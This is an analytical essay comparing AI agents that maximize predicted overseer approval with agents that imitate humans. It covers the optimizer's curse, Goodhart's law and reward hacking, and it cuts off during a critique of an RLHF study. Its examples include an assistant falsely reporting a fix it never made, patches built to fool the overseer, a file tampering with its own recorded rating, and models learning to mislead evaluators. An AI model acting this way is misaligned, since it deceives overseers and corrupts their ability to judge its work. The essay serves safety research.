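# Maximizing predicted approval versus imitating humans: the search for adversarial actions

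## Two ways to choose an action: predicted approval and imitation

An AI system that acts on someone's behalf can choose its actions using predictions about a human, called the overseer. Two of the simplest rules work this way. Under the first, the system predicts how highly the overseer would rate each available action and takes the one with the highest predicted rating. Under the second, it predicts what the overseer would do in its place and does that.

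The two rules lead to much the same actions on most ordinary tasks, but some AI safety researchers have long suspected that they go wrong in different ways. On this view, a system that searches for the highest predicted rating will find strange actions whose ratings it predicts wrongly, while nothing pushes a system that copies a human toward them. An action is adversarial if its high score comes from an error in the prediction or in the overseer's own judgment, whether or not anyone intended this. The question matters in practice because developers use both methods to train language models, usually one after the other.

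### Arthur, Hugh and the copycat

The comparison goes back to essays by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who wanted an alternative to machines that pursue goals of their own. In *Approval directed agents*, first posted in December 2014, he describes an agent called Arthur and a human called Hugh. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it if Hugh considered it at length, and then takes the action with the highest estimate. Hugh doesn't have to rate anything, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs, and Arthur can take a fraction of a second to make a decision that Hugh would hypothetically spend hours on. The standard is Hugh's opinion rather than the truth, so if Arthur plays chess, it makes the moves Hugh thinks are good.

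Christiano recognized at the time that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he does not understand them, and that an agent maximizing Hugh's approval might find and take those actions. Christiano thought the problem was manageable, and suggested that the agent should also choose its internal reasoning steps based on Hugh's approval.

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes the rival agent, a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do in the situation and does that. Since no user is ever literally in a machine's situation, he imagines a user who operates the machine by remote control and whose outputs have the machine's format. The copycat is attractive because it "never does anything you wouldn't do." For example, it will not plot to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place. Christiano ended up against it, mainly because a machine often cannot reproduce what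 the human does, and its nearest approximation may be a bad one.

*Mimicry and meeting halfway* compares predicted approval with imitation. To Christiano, approval seems suited to weak reasoners, which are unlikely to be able to fool the user, and imitation to very powerful ones, which can imitate a human successfully. He expected practical systems to fall between these extremes. A system that is strong in some respects and subhuman in others may be able to manipulate its users but not to imitate them.

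His remark is about fooling a person, which takes some cleverness. If a learned model stands in for the person, a search through enough candidates may find an action that the model scores wrongly, even if the searcher understands nothing about that action, so the searcher's weakness offers less protection than the remark suggests.

### The two agents defined

Fix a situation and the set of actions available in it. For each action a, write:

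- H(a) for the overseer's considered rating of a;
- M(a) for the rating that a learned approval model predicts for a;
- p(a) for the probability that a human in this situation would take a.

The approval maximizer takes the action with the highest M(a) (a* = argmax M(a)). The imitator samples its action from p̂, an approximation of p learned from human behavior, so it does not always take the most likely human action. If p̂ is accurate, it takes rare actions about as often as humans do.

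*Approval directed agents* gives "considered" a concrete meaning. In its simplest version, a program loops over the actions and asks a question-answering system how Hugh would rate each one, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide how good the action was. Christiano kept the period short because very long reflection might change Hugh's priorities in unforeseen ways. A few hours do not help if the overseer cannot understand the action at all, and a learned copy of his judgment cannot evaluate such an action either. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* gives the example of a nanotechnology plan whose terms mean nothing to the overseer. IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is Christiano's later plan for building stronger overseers from weaker ones.

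M(a) is an expected rating, so the scale has to reflect how bad a bad outcome would be. In Christiano's example, Arthur puts the chance that a bridge will collapse at 1%, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. Hugh should have given a fatal crossing a very bad rating, or reserved high ratings for crossings that Arthur knows to be safe. Arthur predicts the ratings correctly here. The problem is the rating convention, and it would remain even if M matched H perfectly.

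Neither definition specifies how the system works internally. An imitator may well contain a planning algorithm, since, as *Against mimicry* points out, planning can help predict what plan a human will follow. It may even be trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system toward whatever earns it reward. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* discusses a 2004 method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng in which one program learns to tell the expert's behavior from the learner's, and the learner then searches for behavior that the program classifies as the expert's. The goal is still imitation, but the learner searches against a learned score for resemblance to the expert. The approval maximizer also searches against a learned score, while an imitator in the stricter sense only fits a prediction and samples from it.

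### An assistant and a failing program

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to repair a program that fails its tests. The assistant can choose among four actions. The numbers are invented, and the ratings are out of 10.

| Action | p(a) | H(a) | M(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | 70% | 8 | 7.8 |
| Make a partial fix, with a note saying so | 25% | 6 | 6.1 |
| Report the failure to fix it | 4.9% | 4 | 4.2 |
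| Confidently report a fix it never made | 0.1% | 1 | 9.0 |

A model could arrive at the 9.0 because a confident report of a fix reads like the reports that accompany real fixes, which overseers like. Humans hardly ever make false reports of this kind, so the training data contain few cases from which the model could learn the difference. The false report is off-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the data the model learned from.

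The model would do very well on an ordinary test, since M would differ from H by only about 0.18 points on average if actions were drawn at the human frequencies. The maximizer still takes the last action every time, while the imitator takes it about once in a thousand tries if p̂ matches p.

The drawback of imitation is that the imitator fixes the bug only 70% of the time, and its actions get an average considered rating of 7.3. The maximizer would fix the bug every time and score 8 if the false report were not an option, which is why anyone would want a maximizer. Because the false report is an option, the maximizer scores 1.

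### How developers approximate the two agents

A language model's action is a whole response, and there are far too many possible responses to loop over, so developers approximate the maximizer in two stages. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda by Jan Leike and colleagues, describes these stages as learning a reward function from the user's feedback, then optimizing that function with reinforcement learning. One reason to use a learned function is that human feedback is too expensive to collect at every step, as Christiano notes in *reward engineering*. He proposes training a learner to predict human judgments and using its predictions in their place.

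For language models, the learned function is called a reward model. Its training data usually consist of comparisons in which people pick the better of two responses, and training adjusts the scores so that the preferred response tends to score higher. These comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the scale from 0 to 10 in the example is a convenience. Reinforcement learning then starts from a base policy (a policy gives each possible response a probability), samples responses, scores them with the reward model, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The resulting policy tends to produce responses with high M, but it need not compute a maximum each time it acts.

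Best-of-n is a cruder method that needs no further training of the policy. The system draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. With n = 1 this is plain sampling, and as n grows it approaches the maximizer, at least among the responses the policy can produce.

A human can also supply the scores directly. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano proposes having an operator review a small random share of the system's actions and training the learner to output the action that would score highest if the operator reviewed it. A learner in such a scheme may exploit the operator's own errors. Christiano warns that increasingly sophisticated systems may find unintended ways to make the user express approval, and mentions imitation as one possible answer.

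Imitation needs only supervised training on demonstrations. Developers collect records of humans doing the task and train the system to assign higher probability to what the humans did. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, argued that imitation was already a dominant way of training machine learning systems, since object recognition systems copy human labelers and translation systems copy human translators. A language model first learns to predict text, much of it written by people, and then usually trains on demonstrations of good responses. Developers then optimize it for reward. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* describes such models as "substantially sculpted by human imitation." To the extent that their later training rewards predicted approval, the assistants people use are imitators that developers have pushed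 some way toward maximizing it.

The usual measure of how far is the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Take actions from a distribution q, ask of each how many times likelier q makes it than p does, and average the logarithm of that ratio:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(a) ln [q(a) / p(a)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and the value is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In the example, a policy that always fixes the bug has a divergence of ln(1/0.7), or about 0.36 nats, from the human distribution. A policy that always makes the false report has a divergence of ln(1/0.001), or about 6.9 nats. Reversing the order gives KL(p‖q), which averages over the human's actions instead and is infinite for both policies, because humans sometimes do things that the policies never do. Supervised training on demonstrations reduces the divergence with the human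 first, KL(p‖p̂). When developers penalize a policy for straying from its base policy during reinforcement learning, they generally put the new policy first.

### The argument in five premises

With the notation in place, the argument for preferring the imitator runs as follows.

1. The approval model errs somewhere: M(a) is much higher than H(a) for at least one available action.
2. Maximizing M finds such errors, so that the chosen action tends to be one the model overrates.
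3. What the maximizer finds in this way is harmful.
4. An imitator does not search for actions with a high M(a).
5. An imitator's actions stay human: whatever it does, a human might have done, and about as often.

An approval maximizer will tend to take harmful actions when its model overestimates how much a human would approve of them, while an imitator will take those actions no more often than a human would.

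Premise 1 requires almost no further assumptions, since a model trained on finitely many ratings will be wrong about something. But the model must overrate a bad action, and the system must be able to take that action. If the model instead underrates a good action, the maximizer becomes less useful but is not drawn toward anything bad.

Premise 2 requires an overrated action to get a higher predicted rating than the best honest one, and even a large error doesn't guarantee that. If the model had given the false report a 7.5, it would have been off by 6.5 points, but the maximizer would still have fixed the bug. Whether an overrated action usually comes out ahead depends on how large the errors get and how many candidates the search covers.

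Even when the model overrates an action enough for the maximizer to choose it, the error may do little damage. Suppose the model overrated code with long, self-congratulating comments and gave 9.0 to a sound fix that contained them. The maximizer would pick that fix, and the user would get a wordy program that works. Premise 3 therefore needs a separate reason to expect that the actions at the top of a mistaken ranking are bad and not merely odd.

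Premise 4 is most likely to hold for an imitator that fits a prediction and samples its actions from it. If M for the false report rose from 9 to 90, this imitator would behave exactly as before, because it doesn't use M to choose. This is true even if it plans internally to predict a human's plans.

The argument depends most on premise 5, which requires p̂ to be close to p for rare actions and in unfamiliar situations, where demonstrations are scarce. This premise is reassuring only if the human's own conduct is acceptable, and it does not rule out the harmful action. An imitator that handled 10,000 repairs a day would still make about ten false reports, compared with 10,000 for the maximizer.

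The case against maximizing predicted approval does not show that imitating humans is safe, and several writers doubt that it is. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) respond to six published arguments that a sufficiently advanced learner trained to imitate humans would put humanity at risk of extinction, and explain why they think each one fails. If they are right, the most serious objection to imitation fails, but an imitator could still make false reports more often than the human it learned from.

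## How picking the top-rated action selects the model's errors

Premise 2 is that maximizing M finds the model's errors. To see when this is true, write the predicted rating as the considered rating plus an error:

M(a) = H(a) + e(a)

The model overrates an action when e(a) is positive. An action can get the top rating because it is good, because the model overrates it, or both. So we need to know how much of the top rating is error, and whether that error leads to a worse action being chosen.

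### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the model has no bias for or against any action, meaning that if many models were trained the same way on different samples of ratings, their errors on any given action would average out to zero. The top score is still too high on average. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 article.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let a* be the action with the highest predicted rating, and b the action that is really best. Then

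M(a*) − H(a*) ≥ M(a*) − H(b) ≥ M(b) − H(b)

The first inequality holds because H(b) is at least as high as H(a*), and the second because M(a*) is at least as high as M(b). Which action is really best does not depend on the errors, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, the amount by which the model overrates its top-rated action, must therefore average zero or more. The proof does not require the errors to be independent or their distribution to have a particular shape.

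The size of the effect does depend on such things. Take n equally good actions whose errors are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 1. The winner is then simply the action with the largest error. Smith and Winkler found that the model overrates it by 0.56 on average when there are two actions, 0.85 when there are three and 1.54 when there are ten. For any n, the average is

∫ x · n F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ f(x) dx

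where f is the normal density and F(x) is the probability that an error falls below x. (For an error of x to be the largest, the other n − 1 must all fall below it, and any of the n actions could be the one that has it.) This gives 2.51 for 100 actions and 3.24 for 1,000. Even a million actions bring it only to about 4.9, because large normal errors are so rare.

The effect is smaller when the actions differ in quality. If three actions have true values of −1, 0 and 1, the model picks the best one 73% of the time and overrates its pick by 0.54 on average. The 2006 article gave this average as 0.22, but *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traced that number to a mistake in the article's simulation. With true values of −3, 0 and 3, the model overrates its pick by only 0.07 on average, because it hardly ever picks the wrong action.

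Shared errors also weaken the effect. Suppose two actions are equally good, and the model is equally likely to overrate or underrate each by one point. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that the model overrates at least one action, so the winning score is too high by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points on average. If the two errors are always the same, the winning score is right on average. When a language model produces a thousand paraphrases of one reply, they probably share most of their error, so the search has far fewer than a thousand independent chances to find a large error.

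### An overrated winner need not be a bad one

In the example with equally good actions, the optimizer's curse does not leave the overseer worse off. The top-rated action falls short of its score, but it is exactly as good as any other action the system could have picked.

If the actions differ in quality, searching for a high M can help a great deal. Let H and e be independent and normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. H and e then contribute equally to M, so on average half of any score is real quality and half is error. The standard deviation of M is √2, so the best of ten scores averages about 1.54 × √2 ≈ 2.18, of which 1.09 is real quality.

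| Number of actions | Winner's M | Winner's H | H if the model made no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

As the search covers more actions, the model overrates the top-rated action by a larger margin, although the action itself also keeps getting better. An imitator that picked one of these actions at random would average zero.

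Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out the real share of a high score when quality and error are normal but may be correlated. If H has variance v, e has variance w, and their covariance is c, the real share is

(v + c) / (v + w + 2c)

The share is one half when the variances are equal and the covariance is zero. Their proof assumes that v is larger than w, but for normal variables the formula also holds when the two are equal. If v is larger than w, the share is always positive. If the errors vary more than the quality, it can be negative. For example, with v = 1, w = 4 and c = −1.5, the share is −0.25, so each extra point of score comes with a quarter-point loss in real quality.

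However, a model like that would be useless from the start, because its scores would be negatively correlated with H even on ordinary actions, and the simplest test would show this. When all the quantities are normally distributed, the real share of a score is the same at low scores as at high ones, so a model that ranks ordinary actions usefully stays useful however hard the system searches.

Majka and El-Mhamdi call this a benign case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. As the search gets more selective, the correlation between M and H among the remaining actions falls toward zero, but the average H of those actions keeps rising.

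*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, by Smith and Winkler, proposes discounting the scores. The method uses Bayes' rule to combine the estimates with a prior distribution over the true values, taking into account how accurate the estimates are. In the table's example, this halves every score. The overseer would no longer be disappointed, but the system would still choose the same action because the order of the scores would not change. The discount can change the choice if the model's errors are larger for some actions than for others, because it then reduces the less reliable scores by more.

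### When errors have heavier tails than quality

Normally distributed errors are unusually harmless because very large ones almost never occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a large value shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function as the value grows. The sizes of stock market crashes, for example, are heavy-tailed.

To see why tails matter, suppose half the actions are good (H = 1) and half are mediocre (H = 0), and the system picks at random among those that score at least m. A good action needs an error of at least m − 1 to reach m, and a mediocre one needs an error of at least m, so the share of good actions among those that pass depends on how much rarer the larger error is. The table gives this share for three kinds of error: normal with standard deviation 1, exponential with mean 1, and a power law under which an error exceeds x with probability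 x^(−2.5), for x of at least 1.

| Required score | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 85% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 64% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 57% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

At a required score of 5, a good action needs an error of at least 4 to pass, and a mediocre one needs an error of at least 5. With power-law errors, the first is (5/4)^2.5, or about 1.75, times as common as the second, so good actions make up 1.75/2.75, or 64%, of those that pass. At a required score of 100, the ratio is only 1.03. Almost every action that scores this high does so because of an enormous error, so one point of real quality makes almost no difference to whether it passes.

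*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) found the same pattern in a model where quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, the average quality of the selected actions rises and then levels off. With power-law errors, it rises, then drops sharply and returns to what it would be with no selection.

They also give a rough limit on how selective it is safe to be when errors have thick tails. If M and H have a correlation of 0.99, which would be remarkable for a model of human judgment, selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

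Heavy-tailed errors do no such damage if quality has an even heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when both follow power laws and the errors have the thinner tail, M becomes an excellent guide to H for the highest-scoring actions, because an enormous score usually reflects enormous quality. But ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 seem unlikely to have this property, since the scale limits how good an action can be.

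Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general version of the power-law result. If the errors are independent of quality and their tails are heavy enough by comparison, then the expected quality of the selected actions approaches the plain average as the required score rises. They call this outcome catastrophic, since all the gains from optimization disappear. (A penalty for straying from the base policy does not reliably prevent it, which is a matter for later.)

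The plain average is also the lowest average quality that selection can produce if the errors are independent of quality. A better action needs a smaller error to reach any given score, so it is at least as likely to reach that score as a worse action. In a reply to a reader, *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains that it does not study unlimited losses because they do not occur when the errors are independent.

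An accurate imitator draws from the human distribution, so its average rating equals the average rating of human actions. An approval maximizer that searched the same distribution using a model with independent errors would do at least as well on average, even if those errors had heavy tails. The maximizer can do worse than the imitator on average only if the model overrates bad actions more than good ones.

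Some evidence also suggests that heavy tails are not the main problem in practice. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an openly available reward model, to score 16,000 responses from the language model Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked roughly normal. Results on 30,000 random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. Both tests measured the distribution of scores rather than of errors, and samples of this size provide little information about extremes that occur less than once in many thousands of draws. Still, the result fits their suggestion that measured cases of overoptimization come from errors that depend on quality.

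### When errors depend on the action

Errors can depend on the action even when they are unbiased and have no heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality, H, is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The model scores very good and very bad actions perfectly, but its errors on middling ones, with H between −1 and 1, are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

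If the system accepts only scores of at least 5, an action can qualify by being that good (probability about 3 in 10 million) or by being middling and having a large error (probability about 1 in 200). The second is nearly 20,000 times as likely. As the required score rises, the average quality of the accepted actions tends to 1, the top of the middling range, because better middling actions need smaller errors to pass. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, which overlooks this. With independent errors of the same size, the average would rise without limit.

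The actions that the model overrates most happen to be middling in this example, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where they are terrible. In their case, quality has no lower limit, and the error distribution has thicker tails at lower quality, although the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality. As the system becomes more selective, the expected quality of the actions it selects falls without limit, because they increasingly come from where the largest errors are most likely, which in this case is among the worst actions.

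Thinner tails do not always help when the errors depend on quality. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, quality is never below 0 and averages 1, and the power-law errors tend to be large when quality is low. When the required score is 100, the selected actions have an average quality of about 0.0001. Making the tail of the errors thinner by one power lowers that average to about 0.000001, because an extreme error is then even more closely tied to low quality.

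### Why learned models err where data are scarce

These examples were built to go wrong, so we need a reason to expect similar errors in a learned approval model. The main reason is that training constrains the model's scores only for actions like those in the training data.

In the usual method, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe in statistical terms, the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends on the difference between their scores:

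P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(first score − second score)))

Training fits the scores to make the observed preferences as likely as possible. Liu and colleagues point out that the comparisons determine a feature's weight only to the extent that the feature affects the difference in score between compared responses.

Suppose a reward model scores coding responses on two features, confident wording and a working fix. In its training data, every confident response contains a working fix and every hesitant one contains none. The model could give 2 points for the wording and none for the fix, none for the wording and 2 for the fix, or 1 point for each. In all three cases, a confident response from the data scores 2 points higher than a hesitant one, so the formula predicts that people prefer it 88% of the time. All three models therefore fit the comparisons equally well. But a confident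 report of a fix that was never made gets 2 points from the first model, 0 from the second and 1 from the third. If training produces the first model, the false report scores as high as a confident report of a working fix.

The model's scores for unusual actions are unreliable, and some of them will be much too high, even though nothing in this example makes the model overrate false reports in particular. Searching for the highest score in a large set tends to select these overrated actions, because that score tends to come from wherever the scores are least reliable.

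Suppose the system considers 1,000 ordinary actions and ten unusual ones, all equally good. The errors in its ratings are independent and normal with mean zero, and their standard deviation is 0.1 for ordinary actions and 3 for unusual ones. The largest error will be about 0.3 among the ordinary actions and about 4.6 among the unusual ones. Only 1% of the candidates are unusual, but the top-rated action is one of them more than 99% of the time. Even if the unusual actions are all two points worse than the ordinary ones, one of them wins about nine times in ten. Unusual actions often are worse. For example, most random changes to a working program break it, and many things that people rarely do are known to be bad ideas.

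Optimization therefore changes which actions the model has to rate. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes strong optimization as pushing a policy into regions that the evaluator's training data barely cover, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. Testing the model on ordinary actions can't rule this out. In the example of the failing program, a test set of 500 human actions has a 61% chance of containing no false report.

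Best-of-n can make any action at most n times as common, because the chance that an action appears among n draws is at most n times its original probability. The average size of the error, counting both overrating and underrating, therefore also grows at most n-fold. In the example, it is 0.18 points at human frequencies, so with n = 3 it can't exceed about 0.55. With n = 1,000 the limit is 180 points, which is uninformative on a ten-point scale.

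El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a measure that looks good on average but fails for the options it rates highest. A recommender system adjusts what it shows according to a user's answers, and the user's tastes drift toward what they have already seen. The measure predicts the user's satisfaction correctly except that it underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, measured and true satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, has a true satisfaction of only 986, while the best available version reaches 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge that such a simple simulation is not compelling evidence about real systems. But it does show that one wrong parameter can be enough to make the top-rated version far worse than the best one.

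### Errors that change nothing, and errors close to home

The average size of a model's errors is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that if the model overrates every action by five points, the system makes the same choices it would make with a perfect model. More generally, any distortion that preserves the order of the actions leaves the best action on top.

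The dangerous error can also be on a common action. Wahi gives an example with five possible outputs. The most common has a probability of 50% and a true value of 0, but the model gives it the highest score, 0.90. Sampling from the base policy gives an average true value of 0.31. Best-of-2 lowers it to 0.18 and best-of-4 to 0.05. The average doesn't improve even at first, because even a small search picks the overrated output more often than sampling does.

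In another of his examples, a policy with a higher KL divergence from the base policy exploits the error less than one with a lower divergence, because it moves away from the overrated output. The divergence therefore doesn't measure harm, though keeping it low can limit how much harm is possible.

I think this objection corrects how the argument is usually told more than it weakens the case against maximizing. Premise 2 requires a bad action that outscores the good ones, and the maximizer will pick that action whether it is common or rare. But the developer is more likely to catch the error if the action is common. In Wahi's example, about half of any sample of ordinary outputs would reveal the model's mistake, so even a small test would find it. The imitator also looks less attractive there, since it produces the worthless output half the time. Testing can miss errors on rare actions, and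 an imitator seldom takes those actions.

### Best-of-n on the failing program

The four actions of the coding assistant make it possible to follow all of this in one calculation. Assume that the base policy matches the human frequencies exactly, and list the actions from the lowest predicted rating to the highest:

| Action | M(a) | H(a) | p(a) | Cumulative probability F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the failure to fix it | 4.2 | 4 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
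| Make a partial fix, with a note saying so | 6.1 | 6 | 0.250 | 0.299 |
| Fix the bug | 7.8 | 8 | 0.700 | 0.999 |
| Confidently report a fix it never made | 9.0 | 1 | 0.001 | 1.000 |

The winner of a best-of-n draw is a given action or a lower-rated one only if all n candidates are, which has probability Fⁿ. To get the probability that the winner is exactly that action, subtract the value of Fⁿ in the row above, a formula that Wahi also uses. For n = 100:

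- The assistant makes a false report with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.095.
- It fixes the bug with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰ − 0.299¹⁰⁰ = 0.905.
- The probabilities of the other two actions are practically zero.

The average considered rating is then 0.905 × 8 + 0.095 × 1 = 7.33, and the average predicted rating is 0.905 × 7.8 + 0.095 × 9.0 = 7.91. The same steps give the other rows:

| n | Chance of a false report | Chance of a real fix | Average M | Average H |
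|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 70.0% | 7.20 | 7.30 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 99.0% | 7.81 | 7.93 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 90.5% | 7.91 | 7.33 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 36.8% | 8.56 | 3.57 |

With few candidates, the search works as its designers intended. Ten candidates almost always include a real fix and seldom include a false report, so the assistant does better than the imitator (the row with n = 1). The average considered rating peaks at 7.96 with five candidates, is below the imitator's from 106 candidates on, and approaches 1 as n grows.

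A developer who watched only the predicted rating would see it keep improving as the number of candidates grew. With ten candidates, the model underrates the assistant by 0.12 points on average, but with a thousand it overrates the assistant by about 5 points.

These results depend heavily on how rare the false report is. If humans made one only once in a million repairs, the best of 1,000 candidates would still be a real fix 99.9% of the time, and the average considered rating would be 7.99. The size of the error hardly matters as long as the false report outranks the real fix, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. A predicted rating of 7.9 would produce the same choices as 9.0 or 90.

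In this calculation, the assistant samples responses like those a human would write and keeps the one with the highest score, without trying to deceive anyone.

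## What adversarial actions are and whether an agent must look for them

The coding assistant's false report gets a 9.0 because the approval model is wrong about the overseer, who would rate it 1 once he had run the program. But a score can also be too high when the model is right about the overseer. He may misjudge the action himself, or the action may change the rating that goes on record. To keep these cases apart, we need two more quantities besides H(a) and M(a):

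- V(a) for the rating the overseer would give if he fully understood the action and its effects;
- R(a) for the rating that goes on record if he reviews the action.

An approval model learns from recorded ratings, so what it learns to predict is R(a). The amount by which it overrates an action is then

M(a) − V(a) = [M(a) − R(a)] + [R(a) − H(a)] + [H(a) − V(a)]

M(a) − R(a) is misprediction, the only error that the calculations so far have included. R(a) − H(a) is interference with the rating process, since without interference the recorded rating would be the overseer's opinion. H(a) − V(a) is the overseer's mistake, which is positive when an action fools him into overrating it.

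Here are the real fix and three adversarial actions, again with invented numbers:

| Action | V(a) | H(a) | R(a) | M(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7.8 |
| Confidently report a fix it never made | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9.0 |
| Submit a patch that fails only on inputs the overseer won't try | 2 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.3 |
| Submit a file that changes its own recorded rating when someone opens it | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |

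With these predictions, the maximizer makes the false report. If the developer improves the model until M equals R for every action, the false report's predicted rating drops to 1. The maximizer then submits the file that changes its own rating, because the improved model correctly predicts a 10 for that action. If the developer then secures the rating software, the maximizer submits the patch that fools the overseer, which scores half a point higher than the honest fix.

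Better prediction therefore removes only mispredictions. It can even make things worse, since the old model gave the file a 2 only because it did not predict that the trick would work.

### Christiano's three examples

Christiano's essay *In defense of maximization*, on the website Arbital, discusses such cases. It assumes the scheme described earlier, in which a human operator reviews a small share of the system's actions. Here the operator reviews them before the system takes them.

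Christiano gives three examples of what could go wrong. An action may be designed to make the overseer misunderstand it and expect impossibly good consequences. The most persuasive argument for a proposal may exploit human weaknesses instead of making an honest case. A proposal may compromise the overseer's computer as soon as he views it, giving the system control of the approval signal.

The misunderstood action and the manipulative argument fool the overseer, while the proposal that compromises his computer interferes with the rating. All three would remain even if the model predicted approval perfectly. Premise 1 doesn't cover them because it compares M(a) with H(a). It should compare M(a) with V(a), and then a developer couldn't make it false just by collecting more ratings.

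Christiano wrote that an approval maximizer looks for adversarial actions, and that "it would be unfortunate to build a system that actively seeks them out." He still didn't think this ruled out the approach, partly because the overseer approves of actions rather than outcomes, which leaves fewer ways to earn approval dishonestly.

The border between fooling and interference is not sharp. Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking by whether the policy exploits surface features, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator or the environment. They class tricks with camera angles as exploiting the environment, along with rewriting tests and tampering with rewards. But if the overseer draws the wrong conclusion from an accurate picture, the policy has fooled the overseer, and securing the equipment won't help.

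### A robot hand in front of the camera

A camera trick of this sort appeared in early work on learning from human comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on simulated robotics tasks and Atari games, using a reward model learned from people's choices between pairs of short clips. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

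OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead moved its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. A model that correctly predicted the evaluators' choices would have given this behavior a high score. The developers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to help the evaluators judge depth.

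The robot didn't need any notion of a camera or an evaluator to do this. If its hand sometimes ended up in the right place during training, the high score would have made that movement more common.

Graders that see only part of what an agent did still have this weakness. *OSReward* (2026) tests AI models that judge whether an agent operating a computer has completed its task. On one benchmark, 88% of the judges' errors were approvals of failed runs. Accuracy fell from 76% to 57% on runs longer than 16 steps, because the judges saw only the last five screenshots, which could not show whether a long task was complete. An agent trained on these verdicts would often earn reward for unfinished work.

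### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models learn to fool people in a similar way. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The design comes close to comparing an imitator with an approval maximizer. Two 7-billion-parameter language models first learned to imitate example answers or programs, and reinforcement learning then trained them to score well on a stand-in for human approval.

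The question-answering model had to pick one of two answers to a question about a long text and argue for its choice. Its reward came from one of two reward models. One was task-specific and imitated earlier human evaluations of such arguments, and the other was general and based on chatbot users' preferences. The programming model received its reward when its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs with only 2.4 simple tests on average.

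In the main study, 35 people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which version of a model they were looking at. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs, counting only questions that a model got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning.

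| Training reward | Change in overall approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved, so in the notation above, reinforcement learning raised M(a) and H(a) but left V(a) about the same. H(a) might not have risen, because people could have rejected what the training reward favored.

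Before reinforcement learning, the model often defended a wrong answer with irrelevant evidence or contradicted itself. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing. Its programs became harder to read, and wrong ones could pass all the tests that evaluators wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. The evaluators spent slightly more time on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they weren't being careless.

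### Was an honest answer available?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that this training was far from ordinary. The reward models in the question-answering experiments received the question, the answers and the argument, but not the text the question was about, so they could not check which answer was right. The language model received only the beginning of each text. Another language model estimated that in 86–88% of cases, that beginning did not contain enough information to answer the question.

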